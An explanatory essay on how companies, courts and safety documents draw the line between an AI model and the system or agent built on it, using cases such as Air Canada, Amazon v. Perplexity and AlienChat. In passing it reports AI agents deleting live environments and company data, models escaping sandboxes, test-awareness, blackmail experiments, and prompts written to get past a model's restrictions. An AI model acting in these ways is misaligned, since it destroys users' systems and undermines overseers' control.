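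Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, focuses on the agent itself. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it, and to decide which steps need a person's approval. As Nugteren notes in a policy brief for the Canadian institute Mila, the framework also covers the risk that, in a group of agents, one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. If the shoe shop followed this advice, it would cap refunds and have a clerk approve large ones, neither of which the AI Act requires. The framework is voluntary, however.

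## Which boundary do companies draw when they sell a product, and when they are sued?

A company can describe the same product one way to customers and another way to a judge. Its advertisements may make the software look more independent than it is. After something goes wrong, the company may call the software a passive tool, blame a supplier's model, or argue that the AI acted alone.

### Agents and assistants on the label

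In June 2025, the market research firm Gartner used the term "agent washing" for vendors rebranding chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents without adding much ability to act. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did. A looser definition of an agent than Gartner's would raise that number.

US authorities have acted against companies that hid the people behind their software. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. Three months later, prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases at any online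 shop. Prosecutors allege that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

In both cases, the company allegedly sold a human-AI system as software that ran on its own. The authorities did not need to define "agent", because each company had made a specific claim about human involvement that investigators could check. A vague label is safer for the seller. If a firm sold the shoe shop a "refund agent" that only drafted emails for a clerk to send, the shop might feel cheated but would struggle to prove that the word "agent" was false.

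Other products have modest names but a good deal of autonomy. Anthropic calls Claude Code, which can edit files and run programs by itself, an "agentic coding tool". Amazon's Seller Assistant used to answer merchants' questions. In September 2025 Amazon turned it into an autonomous agent that monitors accounts, optimises stock and manages advertising campaigns, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon still calls it an assistant, though not necessarily to be evasive, since a product can gain abilities after it is named.

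### Who is shopping on Amazon?

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a web browser called Comet in July 2025. Its optional Assistant can search for products, compare them and help buy them. Amazon did not want the Assistant in its store. Its lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity, in the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, of covertly intruding into the store through its AI agents and disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. He demanded that the agents identify themselves. He drew the boundary around Perplexity and its software together, and treated the customer as someone outside it for whom they claimed to act.

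Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that Perplexity's chief business officer had told Amazon that Comet was not "agentic", although the company's marketing presented it as agentic. This is Amazon's account of a private conversation. In court, Perplexity argued instead that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

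*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung, quoted in a news report on Stockopedia, instead described the user handing Perplexity a key and Perplexity going in.

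Suppose a customer asks Comet to find a phone charger on Amazon. The work is divided like this:

| Step | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| The customer types the request | Customer's computer |
| The browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it | Customer's computer, in contact with Amazon |
| The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it off for analysis | Customer's computer, in contact with Perplexity |
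| Software works out where to go next and sends back instructions | Perplexity's servers |
| The browser follows the instructions and fetches the next page | Customer's computer, in contact with Amazon |

Each side could point to a row that favoured it. Perplexity's servers choose the next move, which makes the system an agent under the working definition. But those servers never contact Amazon, as Amazon's own expert conceded, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

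In March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts. The order, quoted in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, covered software that can "autonomously or semi-autonomously perform actions" on other companies' websites on behalf of a user or at the user's instruction. That description fits both Amazon's view and Perplexity's, because software can act autonomously while following a customer's instructions. The appeals court paused the order and then threw it out on 4 August.

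The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does so without permission, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as writing that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On this reading, the user accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for browsing with an AI.

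This ruling does not show that Comet lacks agency in the technical sense. The judges observed that the Assistant can't operate wholly independently, because it needs a user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. But the shop's mailbox loop also needs a manager's prompt and a model's outputs, and it still adjusts its actions in pursuit of a goal.

The result depends heavily on how Perplexity built the product. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that a court might decide differently if an AI company's own servers contacted the website. If Perplexity moved the browser to its data centre, its case would be weaker, even though the customer could make the same request and receive the same charger. Perplexity's earlier "Buy with Pro" feature placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, so it would have been much harder to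 argue that only users had access.

A law about entering computers can reasonably depend on which computer made contact, but drawing the boundary there gives a customer almost no help in predicting whether the Assistant will buy the wrong charger. The judges kept their decision narrow and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law, which covers compensation for harm.

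Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's post, says that if the user is the one entering Amazon's store, as the ruling implies, Amazon may have a claim against the user. He notes that the judges expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users, and suggests that at some undefined point, the provider's help would lead the law to treat it as the one acting.

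On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Amazon had just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a notice to shoppers that "an unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the conditions they had agreed to. Under contract law, it matters less whether the software or the customer does the shopping, because the customer has accepted Amazon's rules either way.

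Both companies have a financial stake in where the boundary is drawn. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and advertisers don't pay for ads that software skips. Perplexity wants to sell a product that can shop anywhere without asking permission.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

Software can't be an agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts for a principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, requires the agent and the principal to be persons and to agree that the agent will act under the principal's control. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Comet's Assistant is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, no matter how many steps it plans.

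The two meanings also differ in Mobley v. Workday, but in the opposite direction. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He was turned down every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday for discrimination, although Workday was not the employer.

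Workday argued that it supplies software, while its customers set the criteria and decide whom to hire. That boundary leaves Workday outside the hiring decision. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others, and that its software did more than apply their criteria by rote. Judge Lin saw no reason to treat the task differently because software performed it, since that would seriously weaken the laws against discrimination.

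In this argument, the agent is Workday the company. Its software might score one application and stop, without ever receiving data on whether the candidate got the job. That would make the software a poor example of an agent in the technical sense, but it would not affect the company's legal position, which depends on the work that employers delegated to it.

Workday's defence is still serious, because an employer that sets a strict requirement and follows every recommendation without checking it has made its own choices. The judge also had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true, and she did not find that the software had discriminated against anyone.

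Workday announced a product called Recruiter Agent in September 2024, two months after the ruling. It can sell software that is an agent in the engineers' sense and still deny, without contradicting itself, that the company is an agent in the lawyers' sense. Comparing a company's advertisements with its court papers therefore requires checking that "agent" means the same thing in both.

### When the AI gets the blame

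A company can also try to escape responsibility by describing its software as more independent than it is. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

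In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The decision is famous for the tribunal's paraphrase of this argument, which was that the airline was "in effect" suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

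Calling the chatbot an agent was an odd defence. A company is often liable for what its human agents tell customers in the course of their work, so treating the chatbot as a legal agent would probably have weakened Air Canada's case. The tribunal drew the boundary around the whole website, including the chatbot, and held Air Canada responsible for all of it.

The airline's better argument was that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. If the website is a single product, that product did contain the right answer. The tribunal rejected this argument too, because a customer has no way to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Its decision does not bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to the shoe shop if the box on its website misquoted the returns policy.

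*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports a Chinese case with a different outcome. A chatbot gave a user named Liang the wrong location for a university's main campus, insisted it was right, and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that such a promise does not express any legal intent, and the developer did not have to pay.

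Neither decision treated a chatbot as a party that could bear responsibility, yet the customer won in one and lost in the other. The outcomes probably differed because the companies had taken on different responsibilities. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to inform customers about its fares. Liang was using a general chatbot to ask about a university that its developer did not run, and the company had hardly offered the public a bet that was invented mid-conversation. Saying that the software is not a person therefore doesn't settle who pays. In the Air Canada case the company that deployed the software was responsible, in Liang's case the user bore the loss, and in the Amazon case the user was the one who had acted.

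Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not defend a lawsuit by asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. If the shop's mailbox agent sent a customer's refund to a stranger, the customer might sue the shop, the software company and the AI developer, and none of them could use this defence.

AB 316 does not make any of these companies automatically liable, because the customer would still have to prove a claim. Each company could argue that its product did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. The law also does not bar the opposite argument, that the software is a tool in the hands of its user. A company in California that wants to avoid responsibility now has more reason to play down its product's agency than to exaggerate it.

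### Blaming the supplier's model

Because AB 316 lets defendants blame one another, the boundary between a model and the product built on it can still decide a case. A Chinese criminal case over AlienChat, an app for talking to AI companions, shows how. Two developers launched the app in Shanghai in 2023, using language models from outside China that they had connected without the required security assessment or registration. According to ComplexDiscovery, it attracted 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

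In September 2025 a district court convicted the developers of producing pornographic material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The developers blamed the underlying model, which had generated the words, but the court looked at what they had built around it. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that the developers had written system prompts to get past the model's restrictions, and had added popularity rankings and rewards that helped the content spread. Under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, these are all parts of the system rather than the model. Sun and colleagues also interpret the case this way, saying that parts of the system drew out behaviour that the court then attributed to its developers.

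The convictions are not final. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that an appeal hearing opened in January 2026 and that the court adjourned it to obtain expert opinions on the technology. News outlets do not appear to have reported a result since.

Experts could test the developers' argument by sending 1,000 recorded user messages to the model twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with AlienChat's prompt. If the number of explicit replies rose from 10 to 400, the prompt would be responsible for most of them. If it rose only from 380 to 400, the result would support the developers' argument about the model, though they would still have to explain why they kept selling access to it. The test requires the same version of the model, which a foreign supplier may have replaced by now.

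The argument about the supplier is stronger where the builder did nothing to cause the failure. A company that rents a model through an API can't inspect its parameters, and the supplier may update it overnight. The shop's mailbox agent could reject doubtful claims on Monday and pay them on Tuesday, though nobody at the shop had changed a word. Blaming the model would then be accurate, and it would be a fair reason to make the supplier share the cost. It would not be a complete defence, because the shop had let the model's output trigger payments without a check.

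The supplier can similarly argue that it can't see in advance what prompts and tools its customers will add, and may never learn that a particular shop pays refunds without approval. The EU's AI Act tries to address this by giving each company separate duties before anything goes wrong. A court working backwards from the harm needs evidence split between the two companies, such as the exact model version, the prompt and the record of what the software did.

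### Keeping the algorithm, restricting the database

Clearview AI drew a boundary inside its own product. The company collected up to three billion images of people and built a system that lets police upload a photo of a stranger and look for a match. An algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a database stores the embeddings of all the collected faces. When regulators objected that this violated people's privacy, Clearview responded that the algorithm was separate from the database and neutral by itself.

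The algorithm works without the database. It can check whether two photos show the same person, which is useful for unlocking a phone or checking a passport, but it can't identify a stranger in the street. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had sued under an Illinois privacy law, Clearview agreed not to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to the database, and to stop serving public bodies in Illinois for five years. It could still sell the algorithm without the database, and police elsewhere could go on using the whole system.

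The case ended in a settlement, so no court accepted Clearview's argument. Sun and colleagues report that Clearview could continue in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. They attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law.

Whether the settlement drew the boundary in the right place depends on the complaint. It protects passers-by reasonably well from being identified by a shopkeeper or a stalker. It does much less for someone who objects that Clearview trained its algorithm on her photo without asking, because restricting the database doesn't change the trained algorithm. The US Federal Trade Commission drew a wider boundary in a 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The commission made the company delete the models and algorithms it had built from those pictures, as well as photos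 it had kept after customers closed their accounts.

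## When is a choice of boundary strategic, and when is it legitimate?

Most narrow boundaries have an ordinary explanation. Engineers build and test software in parts because a fault is easier to find in a payment module than in a whole shop. Different companies control different layers, so the developer of the shoe shop's model can vouch for the model but not for a password the shop connected later. A supplier also can't know every use of its product. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides responsibility similarly. It treats an agent and the tools it calls as independent, so the agent must reject a tool's false results, and the end user is responsible for using the whole chain of services.

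A boundary is strategic when someone chooses it to get a convenient verdict, even though the purpose of the claim calls for a different boundary. Motives are hard to prove, but readers can check for four signs in advertisements, contracts, test reports and code.

### Four signs

The examples in the table concern the software company that sold the shop its mailbox agent.

| Sign | How it might look | Possible innocent explanation |
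|---|---|---|
| The same party draws different boundaries around one system for different audiences | It advertises an agent that settles complaints, then tells a court that it supplies only a text generator | The audiences asked different questions |
| The conclusion covers more than the evidence did | It tests the model in a chat window and declares the mailbox agent safe | An honest mistake or a careless press release |
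| The claimant controls the part it leaves out | It calls the refund tool "external", although its own programmers wrote it | It tests and reports on that part separately |
| The claimant takes credit at one boundary and disclaims costs at another | It boasts that its agent settled 10,000 complaints, but blames the model for the ones it got wrong | A contract that both sides understood divides the costs |

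One sign is seldom enough to show that a choice of boundary is strategic. Any company that sells a finished product controls parts that a given test leaves out, so control matters mainly because the company cannot claim it didn't know about those parts. The case is stronger when several signs concern the same part, as when a company writes the refund tool, charges for it, omits it from the safety test and later blames it.

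A conclusion that goes beyond its evidence needs correcting, whatever the motive behind it. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes how Houston's school district used scores from a proprietary program to dismiss teachers. The district defended the program by saying that it reliably measured students' progress. But most studies find that teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores that such programs use, so even a reliable measure of students' progress is a poor measure of their teacher.

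### From parts to wholes and back

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of attributing a property of the parts to the whole, as in arguing that a system isn't an agent because none of its parts is. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst explain in *The fallacies of composition and division* when such an inference is valid. The property must be absolute, meaning it involves no comparison with a standard, and must not depend on how the parts are arranged. A chair made entirely of wooden parts is wooden. But a chair made of cheap parts can be expensive for a chair, and two poisonous elements, sodium and chlorine, combine to make table salt.

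Whether a system is an agent depends on how its parts are arranged. The same model, log and refund tool form an agent when a loop connects them, but not when they sit unconnected on a disk. Some other properties carry over from the parts to the whole. If the programmers trained no part of the system on customers' emails, we can conclude, without testing the whole system, that it wasn't trained on them.

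The fallacy of division is the reverse mistake of inferring that the model must have goals because the product pursues refunds. In van Eemeren and Grootendorst's example, a government cabinet is indecisive although every minister in it is resolute, because the ministers want different things. Similarly, the mailbox agent's persistence may come from its loop rather than from the model. The model could still have goals, since some models in Anthropic's blackmail experiments acted harmfully when the prompt gave them no goal. Anthropic learned this by changing the prompt and comparing models, and a claim about the model needs that kind of evidence.

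*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) describes a related error in arguments about AI consciousness. Some part of a system may meet each condition on a list without any single thing meeting them all. The same can happen with agency, which Bent's definition says requires a lasting effect, planning over several steps and a persistent record. A shop might have a script that pays approved refunds every night, a chatbot that plans a customer's return step by step, and a database of past orders. Together they meet all three conditions, but if they are not connected, nothing in the shop uses the record to plan a payment and then makes it.

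Someone who can't defend a broad claim may retreat to a narrower one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle, which he describes in a 2014 post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre. The castle's owner lives in the bailey, pleasant land that is hard to defend. During an attack, the owner withdraws to the motte, a dank tower that is easy to defend, and returns when the attackers give up.

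A seller's bailey might be a line in a brochure, "our AI has no goals, so you can safely connect it to your accounts". When an expert objects, the seller answers that a trained model only maps text to probabilities. That is true of every language model, so it gives the buyer no reason to trust this product. The seller has accepted a correction if they delete the line, but has returned to the bailey if it is still in the brochure a month later.

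Shackel argues that a motte and bailey is a doctrine, or body of claims, rather than a single fallacious argument. Critics can therefore object to it even when different people defend the two positions, as when a company's marketing department makes the broad claim and its lawyers make the narrow one.

### Laundered agency

Rubel and colleagues describe a way of avoiding responsibility that they call agency laundering. It has five conditions:

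1. A person or organisation is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives a causal role in that area to something or someone else.
3. It presents this other party or process as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. Doing so obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happened.

In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She gives the decision to a committee she knows agrees with her, then tells the subject's defenders that the committee decided. If she had set up the same committee because she believed in democratic decisions, it would not be laundering, since setting up the committee would be the only action she had to explain.

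The account fits Air Canada's defence well, at least as the tribunal paraphrased it. The airline was responsible for telling customers about its fares, gave part of that job to a chatbot, and implied that the chatbot was reliable by putting it on its website. Suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions would have hidden the airline's role, but the tribunal did not accept the argument.

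The concept of agency laundering applies less well when a company plays down what its software does. A firm that calls its product a passive tool isn't avoiding responsibility by presenting the software as the decision-maker, though it may be assigning the decision to the customer. The concept is also of little use for analyzing an overbroad safety claim about a system that nobody has used yet, because there are no results to explain. Agency laundering can also occur without a change of boundary, as it does in the case of the committee.

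### The person who takes the blame

The blame can also fall on a human who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But in the air, the pilot, the software and the aircraft work as one system, and people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Because the certificate doesn't cover how they work together, an accident during the handover can leave the pilot as the only part that officially failed.

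In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were switched off whenever that software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless suggested at first that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down and may deserve some of the blame, but a boundary around the driver alone leaves out whoever decided to switch off the Volvo's safety features.

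Crumple zones can arise without anyone intending them, so finding one doesn't prove that a company chose its boundary strategically. Elish also notes that not every automated system produces one. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a fault the technicians had no way of seeing. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer.

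Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone doesn't fit an operator who had real control. According to ICAEW, a British accountancy body, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS watched an AI agent delete company data and could do nothing to stop it. If the agent's supplier had blamed him for poor supervision at that moment, he would have been in a crumple zone. Whoever decided what the agent was allowed to delete would have weaker grounds for objecting to blame. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) instead applies the term to rules that let responsibility shift to the AI itself, which is nearly the reverse of Elish's meaning.

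An article on AIhub adds that operators do the work of preventing failures, while the AI gets credit for the resulting reliability. If the shop's agent gets 50 refunds in 1,000 wrong and a clerk catches 40 of them, the agent is 95% accurate and the agent and clerk together are 99% accurate. A seller who advertises the agent as 99% accurate, then blames the clerk for the ten mistakes she missed, includes her within the system's boundary when claiming credit but excludes her when assigning blame.

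### The signs applied

Bengio and colleagues explicitly limit their safety argument for the Scientist AI to its Predictor. This boundary is legitimate because they are open about it and because LawZero, which controls its own version of the surrounding code, has not blamed that code for any harm or used it to deny responsibility for a drawback. LawZero claims more in its announcement than the argument supports, but it could fix that by specifying that the claim is about the Predictor.

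The AlienChat developers' choice of boundary is much harder to defend, and on the facts that the first court found, it was strategic. They blamed the underlying model for the app's pornographic content, although they had written the prompts that got past its restrictions and had charged customers for the whole app. The model did generate the text, but that doesn't show that the developers bore no responsibility for it. However, there is no clear sign that they described the app differently to different audiences, and the appeal could still change what is known about the prompts.

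In the EU's classification of high-risk systems, the boundary runs around a product's permitted uses, not its parts. A company that advertises its agent for every back-office job but forbids credit decisions in its terms of service gives buyers and regulators different accounts of the same product. The conclusion that the product is not high-risk then rests on one sentence in those terms. The company controls both its advertising and the product's settings, and it profits from lenders while leaving the legal duties to them. This boundary is strategic because it shows all four signs. If a company consistently sells its agent for handling refunds and excludes credit everywhere, the boundary is legitimate, even though the exclusion also reduces the company's legal duties.

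The boundary drawn in the case of Eric Loomis was legitimate, although it looks like a convenient way to keep software outside the decision. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him in the maximum range after referring to COMPAS, a proprietary program that had rated him a high risk for reoffending. The program's developer had made clear that it was not designed for sentencing. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, finding that the score had not been "determinative".

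Rubel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the court avoided agency laundering. The judge had given other reasons, including Loomis's conduct, and the Supreme Court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The boundary left responsibility with the judge, who had the power to decide. This is an acceptable answer to who must justify the sentence, but a less convincing account of how much the score influenced him, because a judge may find independent reasons for a conclusion after seeing a score that supports it.

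### Wide boundaries chosen for effect

Critics can also choose boundaries for effect. If the shop's agent pays a stranger because nobody capped its refunds, a campaigner might say that "this model gives away money" and demand its withdrawal everywhere, including from websites where it can't pay anyone. The campaigner would be using evidence about one deployed system to judge every product built on the model. Khadangi argues that with a wide enough boundary, almost any collection of properties can be described with a single noun.

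People can also use a wide boundary to deny that machines have agency. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes agentic AI as human agency delegated through computers. On this view, a system that breaks out of its sandbox, the isolated space meant to contain it, reveals a human design failure. This boundary is reasonable for deciding who should answer for the damage, but an engineer choosing between two models still needs to know which is more likely to try to break out.

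Both sides chose convenient boundaries in a dispute over an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two AWS outages, according to GeekWire. The newspaper's sources said that in one of them, engineers had let a tool called Kiro make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

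If the sources are right, the outage required both the tool's decision and the permission to carry it out. Either narrower permissions or a more cautious tool would have prevented the deletion. Blaming AI tools therefore leaves out the permissions, just as calling the outage user error leaves out the tool's decision. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that Amazon's engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but that nobody had authorised it to judge that deleting a live environment was the right fix.

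Amazon controlled the tool, the permissions and the engineers' working rules. In December 2025 it had promoted a Kiro agent as one of several that could work for hours or days without intervention, and credited another of them with finding the root cause of over 86% of the problems it handled inside the company. The promoted Kiro agent may not be the version involved in the outage, so the contrast between this advertising and the "user error" defence is only suggestive. "User error" is a fair answer in an internal review meant to decide which setting to correct first. But customers deciding whether to give such a tool access to their own systems have grounds to call the boundary strategic, because it puts the permissions outside "the AI" although the tool can't do its job without them. After the outage, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems.

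## What do developers' safety documents say was tested?

Readers have to look in the documents a company publishes with its AI to learn which boundary it used in its safety tests. Developers long called the main document a model card, because it described a trained model and its test results. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI changed the name to "system card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic did so with Claude 3.7. Google kept "model card", although its documents also cover its products' safeguards.

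A safety document's name doesn't reliably show whether it covers a model or a system. Anthropic lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards" on its website for developers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents the two products as "configurations" of one large language model, so it covers both a model and two systems. Companies often disclose least about the model itself. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

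### Which document covers what

Headline results usually appear in an announcement or on a product page, and the system card explains the tests behind them. A card for a minor release may cover only what is new. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which introduces GPT-5.2, refers readers to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards for most of its safety measures, so anyone assessing GPT-5.2 needs to read all three cards.

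Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers both released and unreleased models, and how the company's own staff use them. It describes internal monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of proposed code changes. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through customers' use. If so, a reader who studies only the product documents will miss the internal system, where Anthropic expects more of the danger.

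In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented this. That may well be true of the products, but the models that escaped were running inside the company, so Hugging Face has less reason than OpenAI's customers to be reassured.

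### Agents without a document of their own

Many companies build agents on models trained by others, and the model's card may be the only safety document available. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 highly agentic, widely used products in detail, rather than more products briefly. It records each product's legal position, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with its surroundings, evaluation and safety. Because the entries are about products, a reader can ask whether a developer tested the agent itself or relied on tests of the model inside it.

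If the company that sold the shoe shop its mailbox agent published nothing on safety and pointed to the model developer's card, the card might still be quite useful. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through a card with sections on sandbox escapes, behaviour during pilot use and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an agent reads). The shop could learn how well the model resists such instructions in Anthropic's tests, but not whether the refund tool checks the date of an order, because Anthropic has never seen that tool.

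If the software company publishes no safety document for its agent, outsiders have no test results to check, and the shop should ask for them before connecting its payment account. The company may have tested the agent but kept the results private or shared them only with customers. The Index covers only widely used products, so its findings may not hold for the many agents that small companies and individuals build.

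Safety documents cover some products only in part. According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarizes the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested the Pro version separately only where its extra parallel computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. The rest of the safety case for Pro depends on tests of ordinary GPT-5.5. This approach works only if OpenAI correctly predicts where the extra computation will matter.

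In the change log of its card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Outsiders have begun to review these documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not how safe the models were.

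### Four results and the setups behind them

Headline results about recent products come from very different configurations.

| Result | What the developer ran | Safeguards | Does the figure include people's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Mythos 5.2 with a chance to reach beyond its sandbox | Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox | No, it counts the model's actions |
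| GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol | A simulation using over 54,000 internal tasks from OpenAI's Codex | The figure counts flagged behaviour, whether or not a safeguard would have stopped it | No, it counts flags on the model's behaviour |
| Fable 5 blocked a known jailbreak, a way of getting round safety measures, in over 99% of cases | Fable 5 with a new classifier | On, since the classifier was the thing under test | No, it counts blocked attempts |
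| No report in a biology trial scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Teams of people using Mythos 5.2 with tools | Looser on biology than Fable's | Yes, people wrote the reports with the model's help |

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the sandbox result. The earlier Mythos 5 had gone outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Weakening the sandbox is a reasonable way to find out what a model will do when it has the chance, but the resulting rate does not predict how often the model would escape from a well-built one. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which, according to Anthropic, makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

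The result would be of limited use to the shop because its agent already has the password to the payment service and can lose the shop's money without leaving its sandbox. Readers can also lose track of the test setup when a headline omits it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) specifies controlled testing in its summary but not in its headline.

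For the Astra comparison, OpenAI used its own staff's coding tasks, which are closer to what Codex customers do than to answering customer complaints. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that was harder to spot, though nothing shows that it did. OpenAI has since added monitoring similar to its internal monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools.

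The jailbreak figure reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) concerns the technique that prompted the US government's export controls in June. It is good evidence that the new classifier catches that technique, but not evidence about other techniques or about what the model would do without the classifier.

The biology trial is the only one of the four that tests a human-AI system. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reports that graders thought the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Most participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The teams also had serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular product interfaces and tools, not necessarily to the model's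 abilities. With a better interface, the same model might have helped the teams write better reports, so the low feasibility scores need a margin like the ones developers leave for elicitation.

None of the four figures measures how well a person catches an agent's mistakes before they do harm, although some products depend on people doing this. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*, reports that Anthropic requires human review when companies use Mythos 5 to scan for vulnerabilities. A test of the model alone could not show whether reviewers notice a false alarm or approve a bad fix when tired.

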